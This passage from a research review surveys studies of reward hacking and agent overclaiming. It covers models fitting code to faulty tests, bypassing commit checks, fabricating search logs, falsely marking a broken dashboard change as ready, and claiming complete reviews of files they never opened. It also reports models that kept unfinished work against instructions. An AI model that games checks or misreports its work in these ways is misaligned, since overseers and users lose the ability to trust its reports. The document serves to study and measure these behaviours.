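The average response had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The rubrics' weighting may explain this result. Across nearly 13,000 items, those that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those about errors or other things to avoid carried 8.6%. During training, the share of items that responses satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell slightly in the second, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the judges without a rubric rated the trained model's responses slightly less safe.

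It is much easier to list the facts a good response should contain than all the ways a response can mislead.

The 78.4% figure depends on the judges' instructions, which were to rate conciseness before giving an overall score and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter accurate response. The scale for factual correctness also counted mistakes, so a response nearly three times as long would get a lower rating even with the same proportion of false claims. For a given question, responses that met more of the content items contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed (a correlation of −0.01). A patient would still read more false statements in the longer response, but the judges' ratings are weaker evidence that a larger share of the model's claims had become false.

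The same trained model lost much less on HealthBench questions, where its overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Its responses also grew less on these questions, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8, which seems a likelier explanation for the smaller drop than the one Mahmoud and colleagues give. They attribute the milder results to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of the weight on things to avoid. But those rubrics can't explain the smaller drop in these ratings, because the model had trained on the old rubrics and the judges didn't see any.

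The link between the rubrics' contents and the longer, worse responses is also only a correlation, because the team didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

Results in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) also suggest that longer responses can explain gains from this kind of training. After training on rubrics written by people, a model raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares responses in pairs, from 30.0% to 46.4%. With a correction for length, the win rate was 28.2% before training and 28.0% after.

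### Biases planted in the grader

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a grader has or when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added a known bias to the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to a language model's rubric score whenever a response had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise, or a set format. Because they recorded the score and the bonus separately, they could see when the bonus began to drive the reward.

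They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bias on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs:

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
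| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good response has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one has it, measured over the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation. If one in five good responses and one in three poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.5, and the ratio is 0.5. The policy was slower to exploit features with low ratios. This may be because training reinforces everything in a successful response, so a feature that often appears in good responses spreads before the bonus has much effect. There were only six runs, but the pattern also held when the team changed the size of the bonus.

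The policy didn't exploit two of the biases, one toward blessings in the instruction tasks and the other toward a set format in health answers. The team suspects that the model rarely produced either, so training had little to reinforce.

Of the planted biases, self-praise took the longest to appear and hurt performance the most. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, while training without a planted bias raised it to 33.3. On HealthBench, training with the bonus lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

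Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find when the exploitation began from training logs. They gave it the questions, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. By comparing early and late responses, it detected all six cases and was off by 20 training steps on average. A general coding agent, Claude Code, also detected all six but was off by 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model behind it. Simpler monitors that checked one training step at a time missed three.

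This comparison covers only runs in which exploitation occurred, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A bonus of 0.5 for one clear-cut feature is also easier to find than a real grader's mixture of small preferences. The experiment is better evidence about how exploitation develops than about how well a detector would work in ordinary training.

### Better graders, penalties and changing rubrics

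The evidence is best for using stronger graders. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the strong grader cut the loss in overall quality, as judged by GPT-5.4 without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. When He and colleagues trained a grader on experts' verdicts, its agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The main obstacle is price, because training needs a verdict on every response. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Yang and colleagues used only for periodic checks, costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

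When some answers can be checked exactly, developers can mix rewards for correct answers with rewards for checklist items. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which the mix beat either kind of reward alone.

There is little evidence that adding penalties for errors works, though it is the obvious remedy for rubrics that mostly list what to include. Early in He and colleagues' training runs, the policy added remarks that could mislead the grader, such as "all instructions are followed". The team then added two criteria to every rubric, one against such self-evaluation and one against responses that break off at the end. They report that these criteria solved the problem, but they support this with examples and give no rates.

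In contrast, when Gunjal and colleagues removed the "pitfall" items from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a language model writing a rubric can't easily predict the mistakes a policy will make. Their instructions may also have contributed. They told the rubric-writing model to begin each medical pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and penalizing a response for not mentioning something has the same effect as rewarding it for including that thing.

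A different kind of penalty makes padding itself reduce the score. At Alibaba, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained AI graders to write critiques that match those of human experts. A reward for recall, the share of the expert's points that the critique covers, tended to cause reward hacking. They therefore used the F1 score, which also takes account of precision, the share of the critique's points that match the expert's:

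F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the expert made 4 points, a critique that covers all 4 but adds 12 others has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. A critique with 3 of the 4 points and nothing else has an F1 of 0.86. The same calculation could work for medical answers, but the expert's list would have to be nearly complete. Otherwise, correct points that the expert left out would lower the score.

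Penalties can also be too heavy. A blank response contains no false statements, so a rubric that mostly rewards avoiding errors could bring back the empty answers that exploited process reward models.

Rezaei and colleagues change the rubric during training. For each question, a language model compares eight pairs of responses, one from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and turns the differences into new criteria. Some of these discourage padding, such as one that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". The best-performing version raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics to 55.0%, and from 28.0% to 30.4% after correcting for length. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%. The gains are real but modest once length is accounted for, and they didn't measure whether false credits became rarer. *Rubrics on Trial*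 (2026) also revises rubrics and tries to discourage unnecessary criteria, but its method needs a separate process for each question and relies on an AI judge that may be unable to check complex work.

Yang and colleagues leave the rubric unchanged but ignore a random part of it at each training step, so the same tidy summary no longer earns a reward every time. With half the criteria left out, the independent score late in training averaged 57.4% in science and 30.1% in medicine, compared with 50.4% and 28.2% for the full rubric. The scores still fell after their peak, but more slowly.

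The medical gains may be noise. The team ran this method twice in only one medical setting, with a 4-billion-parameter policy. Those two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1% late in training, compared with 23.2% for training on the full rubric.

Stopping the science run with the full rubric at its peak of 67.5% would have preserved more quality than ignoring criteria did. A developer with only a weak grader can't see that peak in the grader's scores. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to estimate when it occurs without another grader. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and compare how likely it is to write those responses with and without the rubric. As training teaches the policy to include the required content unprompted, the two likelihoods move closer together. In all four runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

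But this measure uses the rubric as its target, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, the measure kept improving until the end of training, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

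## Experiments that change what a model believes about its grading

In the training experiments, the policy learned about its grader only through its scores, over hundreds of updates. A trained model can also find out how its work will be scored by reading its instructions or the scoring script, and adapt at once. Researchers can therefore give the same model different information about the grading and see whether its behavior changes.

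### One faulty test

In August 2026, researchers published an experiment of this kind on partial credit. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write a function that recognises prime numbers and to submit it by running a script. The script ran six tests, one of which wrongly treated 7 as not prime, so a correct function passed only five. The model could pass all six only by fitting its function to the mistake, which is a form of task gaming, or taking actions that seem to complete a task but don't. The model couldn't correct the test or ask anyone about it.

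The design comes from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of coding problems whose tests contradict the written task. A model can pass all the tests only by taking a shortcut, so nobody has to judge whether a passing solution was an honest attempt.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro could read the line of the script that computed its reward. The researchers tried two versions of that line:

| Scoring | Reward for a correct program | Reward for faking a full pass | Gain from faking |
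|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraction of tests passed | 5/6 | 1 | 1/6 |

The researchers report that the model faked a full pass more than ten times as often under all-or-nothing scoring. The difference went in the same direction whether or not the prompt explicitly forbade fitting the program to the tests.

This is a favourable case for partial credit, because the program that scored 5/6 was correct. The experiment doesn't show what a model does when the honest alternative is an unfinished program.

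The researchers also varied the size of the partial credit. The model didn't fake more when the credit was smaller, and if anything it faked less. This is hard to explain if the model simply maximizes reward. Such a model would fake a pass under both scoring rules, since 1 is more than 5/6. A model that was somewhat reluctant to cheat, or deterred by the risk of detection as in the inequality for disguised failures, would fake more often as the reward for honesty fell. The researchers suggest that the model mainly distinguishes between total failure and partial failure.

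However, they seem to have varied the credit by changing the number of tests. With two tests instead of six, a correct program earns 1/2 instead of 5/6, but the faulty test is also much easier to notice. With six tests, the model usually took the fault for a genuine bug. The researchers think it may have suspected a trap when there were fewer, which could have hidden the effect of the larger gain from cheating. Keeping all six tests and changing their weights would be a cleaner comparison.

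They also speculate that the model cheats more when it finds the scoring unfair, in proportion to the gap between the reward it deserves and the reward it gets. A correct program deserves 1, so the gap is 1 under all-or-nothing scoring and 1/6 under fractional scoring. The gain from faking is the same in each case, so this experiment can't distinguish a sense of unfairness from an ordinary interest in reward. The finding about the size of the credit is equally strong evidence against both explanations.

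Giving the model an honest alternative also reduced the faking. When the researchers let it ask the user a question or edit the tests, the rate of faking fell from 12.2% to below 1%.

### Credit that has to be earned

In the prime-number task, the model could score 5/6 with a program it could easily write. Other researchers ran a follow-up experiment in which partial credit required a lot of work. They gave Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller coding model, a program with 258 type errors, which are places where the code misuses a kind of data or doesn't declare it properly. The model had to install a check that blocks any commit (a saved change) while these errors remain, then make a commit that passes it.

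In 71 of 100 runs, it gave up without repairing anything. The researchers then added a paragraph about grading to the instructions. One version announced that only a clean commit would earn credit, and the other that the score would be the fraction of errors fixed:

| Announced grading | Runs with a repair that the type checker confirmed | Runs that got round the check |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 1 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
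| Fraction of errors fixed | 41 of 100 | 12 of 100 |

The promise of partial credit made the model work but didn't make it cheat less. None of the runs with partial credit finished the job, though 18 of them reached the 100-step limit in the middle of a repair. The two experiments used different models, so the kind of credit may not be the only reason their results differ.

One run under the fractional rule ended with 1 error, down from 258, for a score of 0.996, and the model reported "substantial progress". That error was a syntax error in a file the model had rewritten. Type checkers usually stop at a syntax error, so the score may be high only because the checker stopped early. Nobody trained a model on these scores, but a policy trained on them could learn to break one file, which is much easier than fixing 257 errors.

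### Weaker and stronger graders

The first group of researchers used an earlier version of the type-checking task to test whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro distinguishes between graders. When no grader was mentioned, the model left the errors unfixed in 69 of 100 runs, usually by installing a check that covered fewer files than the instructions required.

They then told the model that a grader would review whether the check covered every file, and that it would have to redo any rejected work from scratch. They varied only the grader, which was a script that searches for patterns in text, a language model, an unspecified grader, a person, or a senior engineer who maintains the code. Weak graders such as the script reduced the shortcuts less than strong ones such as the engineer. In its reasoning, the model guessed what each grader would look at. When the grader was the script, the model often wrote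 a check that contained the expected text but didn't run in every case where it should have.

The announcements also restated a requirement that the model had often read loosely, so clearer instructions may explain part of the general drop. Clearer instructions can't explain why the results differed between the script and the engineer, because both announcements contained the same requirement. But mentioning a senior engineer may have suggested both that the work was important and that someone would notice a shortcut.

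With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the researchers varied how much of the work they said the grader would see. Shortcuts became steadily rarer as the review widened from whether the files existed to their contents, then to all the changes, and finally to every command the model had run. The researchers also let the model choose between two reviews after it had finished. It nearly always chose the one that would miss its shortcut if it had taken one, and always chose the more thorough one after an honest run.

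A model that expects its grader to check its method may fake the method and still cheat. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-120B had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, but it could also look the number up, which the rules forbade. Cheating fell sharply when the researchers told the model that a grader would read every command. It stayed about the same (45 of 94 runs, compared with 41 of 98) when they said the grader would read only a log of guesses and look for a systematic search. In 26 of those 45 runs, the model made up entries in the log. When a written summary counted toward the grade, the model described a legitimate search in 46 of the 50 runs where it cheated.

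### Announcing that a check is back

The most realistic of these experiments used a web dashboard that took about 250 milliseconds to draw. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to cut this to under 150 without changing how the dashboard looked. It was told to mark the change as ready if it succeeded, or to undo its work and leave the change as a draft if it failed. A change marked as ready would go live automatically. The automatic test of speed and appearance was broken, so nothing would stop a false claim of success.

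In 2 of 77 runs, the model met the time limit by spoiling the picture, noted in its reasoning that no test would catch this, and marked the change as ready. The researchers resumed one of these runs many times from just before the decision. In some continuations, they inserted a notice that the test was working again, which ended the false claims of success. A control notice saying the test was still out of order had little effect.

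This is good evidence that expecting to be checked can determine whether the model makes a false claim. The evidence comes from continuations of a single run, chosen because the model had cheated in it, and the researchers don't claim to know how often this happens.

In a second run, the machine was overloaded and gave erratic timings, none below 150. The model added up rough estimates to get about 149 and marked the change as ready. When the researchers continued this run from an earlier point, the model marked the change as ready in 73 of 96 continuations, and in 55 of 57 after the notice that the test was back. The researchers say that the model had deluded itself and so had no fear of being caught. A simpler explanation is that a working test gives the model a reason to submit, because the test will answer a question that the model can't. Submitting still broke the instructions, but it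 was less likely to mislead anyone when the test was running.

In some runs, models gave weight to unfinished work even though they had been told to undo it. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code sometimes missed the time limit and kept their changes anyway. In one case, DeepSeek acknowledged the instruction in its reasoning but objected that it had made the dashboard 35% faster and that "Reverting would lose all that progress."

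The researchers consider whether the model kept the work to benefit the user or because it valued the work itself, and they take its disobedience as strong evidence against the first explanation. The disobedience seems like weak evidence, because a well-meaning engineer might also refuse to throw away a 35% improvement. In a more telling test, they announced that the project was cancelled, that nobody would keep any of the changes, and that no further work was needed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, often kept working, although the work could no longer help anyone.

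The models' written reasoning doesn't settle such questions. In the prime-number task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro often decided to submit an honest program and then added a sentence that seemed to reveal its motive, such as "Wait, I just want to pass." When the researchers made the model write something else at that point, the rate of faking fell by only about 5 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance.

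### Beliefs instilled by training

A model may also doubt what it reads in a prompt about grading. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* warns that an experimenter can't just write that a certain answer leads to shutdown and assume the model will act as if this were true.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to avoid this by changing a model's beliefs through training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can exploit a test out of habit, without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave perfectly as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

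To measure it, the team had a language model write thousands of articles, memos and style guides about a fictional world. In one version of this world, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) while users prefer ordinary loops. In another version, the preferences are the other way round. The team trained one copy of a model on each version, using about 9,200 documents per copy, and gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. The measure is

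grader gap = rate of comprehensions if the grader rewards them − rate if the grader rewards loops

The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. They contrast the grader's preferences with another party's because, in early trials that described one party at a time, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

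To check the measure, the team trained three models, each to please a different party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership), and tested whether the measure could identify that party. On short Python tasks, it identified all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader.

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew during training, while gaps between pairs of other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

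They also applied the method to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while in the other the two preferences are swapped. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
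|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed little, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its promise in nine cases out of ten. A developer who saw only the second result could easily conclude that the model was honest.

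"Siding with the grader" may be too strong a description of the coding-style results. In their written reasoning, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader's preferences much more often than anyone else's, which almost never came up. In many runs, the model may have recalled only one of the two preferences it had learned, instead of weighing both and choosing the grader's. This doesn't explain at least one run of the promise task, in which the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership condemned broken commitments and then broke its promise anyway.

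Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two further models on coding tasks with a reward for passing unit tests, and both had learned to tamper with the tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap was 86 points for the model based on GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned tampering, so Redwood's training seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

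Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the conflict in the prompt. Both the early and the late o3 checkpoint leaned toward the grader's preference, but the late one didn't consistently lean further. Some models recognised the prompt as a test, and in one case a model chose the users' preference because it expected the test's graders to reward that. The team concludes that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't rank checkpoints by it. The argument is partly circular, because it assumes the ranking from the document method is correct. Even so, models may also see through the announced graders in the type-checking task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never mentioned being tested in 101 runs of the dashboard task, but it could have recognised the test without saying so.

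Training on documents produces a new model that may differ from the original in unintended ways. If the gap is small, the reason may be that the model did not recall the documents. The trend in o3 comes from only one training run and mostly short tasks.

### From a model's reactions to its training

Changing a prompt shows how a finished model reacts to a scoring rule, but not where the reaction came from or what the model would learn from training with that rule.

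Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, address the first question by comparing four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They built eight settings that allowed specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. In one, a customer service agent could withhold the link to a rating form from angry customers. In another, a script checked only the format of the model's answers to several tasks, one of which had an empty description.

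All four models gamed their tasks more after the training, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models had trouble getting far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't tell whether the training rewarded similar exploits or taught a style of reasoning that leads to them. The same uncertainty applies to the overselling in ordinary use that Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes.

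They also tested instructions that told models to skip any task they couldn't solve. With these instructions, made-up answers to the empty task fell below 3% for every model except xAI's Grok 4, where they fell to 7%. A similar option worked less well in the settings with a faulty coding test. As in the prime-number task, permission to stop could reduce gaming even though it didn't raise the score for an honest failure.

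None of these studies trained a model under two scoring rules and compared how often it faked. A calculation suggests that partial credit might help less in training than it did in the prompt. If a policy trains on the prime-number problem with GRPO, and one of 16 attempts fakes a full pass while the other 15 submit a correct program, the fake gets the same advantage under both scoring rules. This is because GRPO rescales the rewards, so a gap of 1/6 has the same effect as a gap of 1.

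Partial credit could still make fakes rarer at the start. If it cut the rate from 12% to 1.2% per attempt, the share of groups with at least one fake would fall from 87% to 18%. Training would then start reinforcing faking later, but each fake in a group of honest attempts would get the same boost as before. In versions of GRPO without that scaling, the boost would be a sixth as large but still positive.

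## Reports from the use of AI agents on long tasks

The models in those experiments had some idea of who would score their work and how. On an ordinary job, the grader is usually the person who asked for the work. If the job takes an agent hours, that person may read little besides the final message. A model that has learned to look successful would probably try to do so in that message.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in April 2026 that current models oversell their work. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* draws mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He gave them hard tasks that no simple script could check, and often left groups of agents running unattended for a long time. He expects much less trouble when a person works closely with a model on typical software tasks. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work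 less.

On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then reported that it was done. Its final messages often listed many completed items, sometimes with check marks, and omitted or played down what was missing. The missing parts tended to be difficult ones that a quick check would miss.

Greenblatt once had Opus 4.5 convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one job while it waits for another. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept calling the old ones. The existing tests passed because they ran code that hadn't changed. A grader that relied on those tests would also have given full marks to a model that changed nothing. The model's summary described an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it answered that it hadn't.

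Greenblatt tried to keep the model from stopping early by using a checklist. The model could end a session only by writing that it had completed everything, and it sometimes wrote this when it hadn't. When a reviewing model pointed out missing work, the model doing the task cited time constraints that didn't exist. Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete. Greenblatt attributes this mostly to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, because models tended to start stopping early after they had used up much of their window.

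### When the reviewer is another model

A second model caught many problems when Greenblatt told it to review the work critically and ignore the existing descriptions. But reviewers were sometimes persuaded by write-ups that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. When agents launched their own reviewers, the agents' instructions sometimes led to softer reviews. Reviewers' ratings could be a poor measure of real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated achieved less but looked better.

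In one project, several agents tried separately to raise a score, and another model merged their approaches. One of the approaches was blatant cheating. The merging model described that approach without clearly flagging the cheating, so Greenblatt wasted time having the merged version tuned. When he asked about cheating, the model identified it immediately.

He estimates that reviews and prompts tailored to the problem solved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of another. He also saw more cheating when he put more agents on a task, for example by running several attempts and keeping the best.

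Selection alone could produce that pattern, even if no model learned anything from the reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cheats on one attempt in ten and the reviewer always prefers a cheating attempt to an honest one. If a developer keeps the best-reviewed of eight attempts, the model will have cheated on that attempt 57% of the time.

### Misrepresentation or poor judgment

Greenblatt calls the general tendency apparent-success-seeking. A model with this tendency tries to look as if it has performed well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He describes it as a patchwork of habits that were rewarded in training, not as a plan or deliberate sabotage.

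He expects the main cause to be how developers grade hard-to-check tasks. More specifically, he guesses that training rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might clearly fail and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. He calls this guess tentative and gives no probability for it. He is also unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers corrected the rewards on all their current training tasks.

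A reader commenting on the Redwood Research post suggests that the models may instead be unable to assess their own work. A model that can't tell that a conversion is unfinished will report it as finished, whatever its training rewarded.

Some false reports look like honest mistakes. Anthropic published a transcript in which one of its researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to watch a set of automatic tests until they passed. Over three days, the model repeatedly reported that it was watching them, although the helper agent it had assigned to the job had stopped long before. The researcher kept noticing failing tests before the model did. The model may have assumed that the helper was still running because it had launched it.

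Models usually report that they haven't finished as soon as someone asks. This is Greenblatt's best evidence against the rival explanation, because it suggests that they had the information all along. But the question is also a hint, and a model may agree with it without having had that information.

A small experiment from August 2026 shows how far such agreement can go. After a coding assistant gamed a test, a researcher set out to measure apparent-success-seeking. The researcher gave four models a spam filter's instructions, the 20 messages used to test it, and its score of about 75%, then asked them to improve the instructions by adding about ten more varied examples. Copying the test messages into the instructions would raise the score without making the filter better at recognising spam.

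GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied a test message in 20 runs each. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 11 runs and Qwen3-Coder in 15, and the models disclosed the copying in only 2 of those 26 runs. In a second message, the models were then told that some examples looked identical to test cases and were asked for new ones. In 5 of the 26 runs, the model copied test messages again, and in one of those 5 it introduced them as "genuinely new".

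The researcher sent the same complaint to GPT-5 and Sonnet 5, which hadn't copied anything. Sonnet 5 had imitated the pattern of some test messages, so the complaint against it was partly fair. Neither model objected in any of its 20 runs, so an admission is weak evidence of what a model knew. A better test would be to ask the same question after finished and unfinished jobs and compare the answers.

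The researcher proposed measuring apparent-success-seeking as the gap between an easily fooled score and a sound one. For example, if copying raised the filter's score on the 20 test messages to 100% but the filter recognised only 75% of new messages, the gap would be 25 points. The experiment counted only copied messages and never ran the filters, so the gap remains unmeasured. Misunderstanding the request may also explain some of the first-round copying, though it is a less likely explanation for the copying after the complaint.

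There are other ways to tell the two explanations apart. Poor judgment alone should sometimes make a model too pessimistic, yet Greenblatt almost never saw one express doubt about the quality of its work. Poor judgment also shouldn't make a model leave out facts it has just stated in its own reasoning. It should affect claims about how good the work is more than claims about what the model did, such as which files it opened.

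### Research projects that experts checked

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports such omissions. Owen and Bye's research group, Epoch AI, asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

The technique from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. According to Owen and Bye, the technique from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 didn't improve performance.

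Both models had reported better results than these, but they got them by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1 point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the average, even if the technique has no effect.

The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described their techniques at length but barely acknowledged the existing methods behind them.

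A simple inability to judge the work doesn't explain these omissions, but Owen and Bye leave open whether the models cheated intentionally, were confused or behaved incoherently.

Other agents have been much more candid. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use, plus a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

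The agents' papers were poor, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking when they read the code and logs. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when experiments failed. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, and the agents acknowledged this in their completion reports.

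The agents' candour had limits. One agent tried a few ways to detect a certain kind of change in data and concluded that no such method could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". The agents' reviewer mostly chose "Weak Reject" for papers the experts rejected outright. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewing tools and cited its favourable verdict in their final reports. These look more like errors of judgment than attempts to hide a failure.

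When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The same model had inflated its results in Epoch AI's test. One possible reason is that Epoch AI's task had a score to beat, whereas a negative result is respectable in a research paper. With so few projects, the difference could also be due to chance.

Wrong answers can take a lot of work to identify even when an AI system makes no false claims about its process. In June 2026, the second round of First Proof, a test organised by mathematicians, gave AI systems ten research-level problems. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system got six or seven basically right. The score is a range because some proofs were borderline for acceptance by a journal with minor revisions.

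The organisers paid experts to meet at Harvard for two days to grade the answers. One organiser, Lauren Williams, called grading an AI solution "kind of a painful, thankless task". Some wrong answers cost almost $1,000 in model use. A mathematician who received ten answers from the best system would still have to find out which three or four were wrong, and a confident presentation doesn't help to identify them.

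### Files that the agents never opened

A log shows immediately whether an agent opened a file, whereas checking a proof may take days. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used this to check 12 released models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They set five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job had 100 to 240 files that counted toward the measurement, and all the material fitted into each model's context window.

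The test was lenient. A file counted as covered if the agent or one of its helpers saw a single line that appeared in no other file. Even so, 774 of 1,140 reviews, or 68%, missed at least one file. An AI judge then compared each report with the list of files the agent had covered. The table shows seven of the models:

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Of these: claimed to be complete | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
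|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| All 12 models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it usually did not mention the gap. The agents had instructions to explain how they scoped their review, so by leaving the gap out, Grok 4.6 failed to answer.

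These results are harder to blame on poor judgment, because an agent can tell from its own context which files it has opened, without having to assess its work. Agents that rely on helpers have less of this record, since they may be repeating what a helper told them. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on helpers' claims without verifying them.

Poor judgment affected what the agents found. The team had planted defects in the files, and agents failed to report about 17% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence. In a separate check, the team gave a model a faulty proof. When it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly, apparently without noticing the change. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none.

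The false claims of a complete review mattered to the user because the agents that made them missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof job, where the defects were harder to find. A grader that only counted the defects found would therefore have scored the honest incomplete reviews lowest.

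In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of helpers. Requiring them raised the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader, by a false claim or by silence, from 81% to 94%. But it also made incomplete reviews much rarer, so misleading incomplete reviews fell from 46% to 31% of all reviews.

These percentages don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The team designed the jobs to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly against Claude Opus. They also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes where an agent departed from what its user wanted. That figure doesn't measure how often sessions contain an inaccurate report.

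People can also disagree about what counts as a false report. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, lists 13 confirmed over-claims out of 15 provisional ones. In one of the 13, the agent first said it had implemented both functions, then disclosed that its own tests had failed because a package was missing.

### Whether newer models have improved

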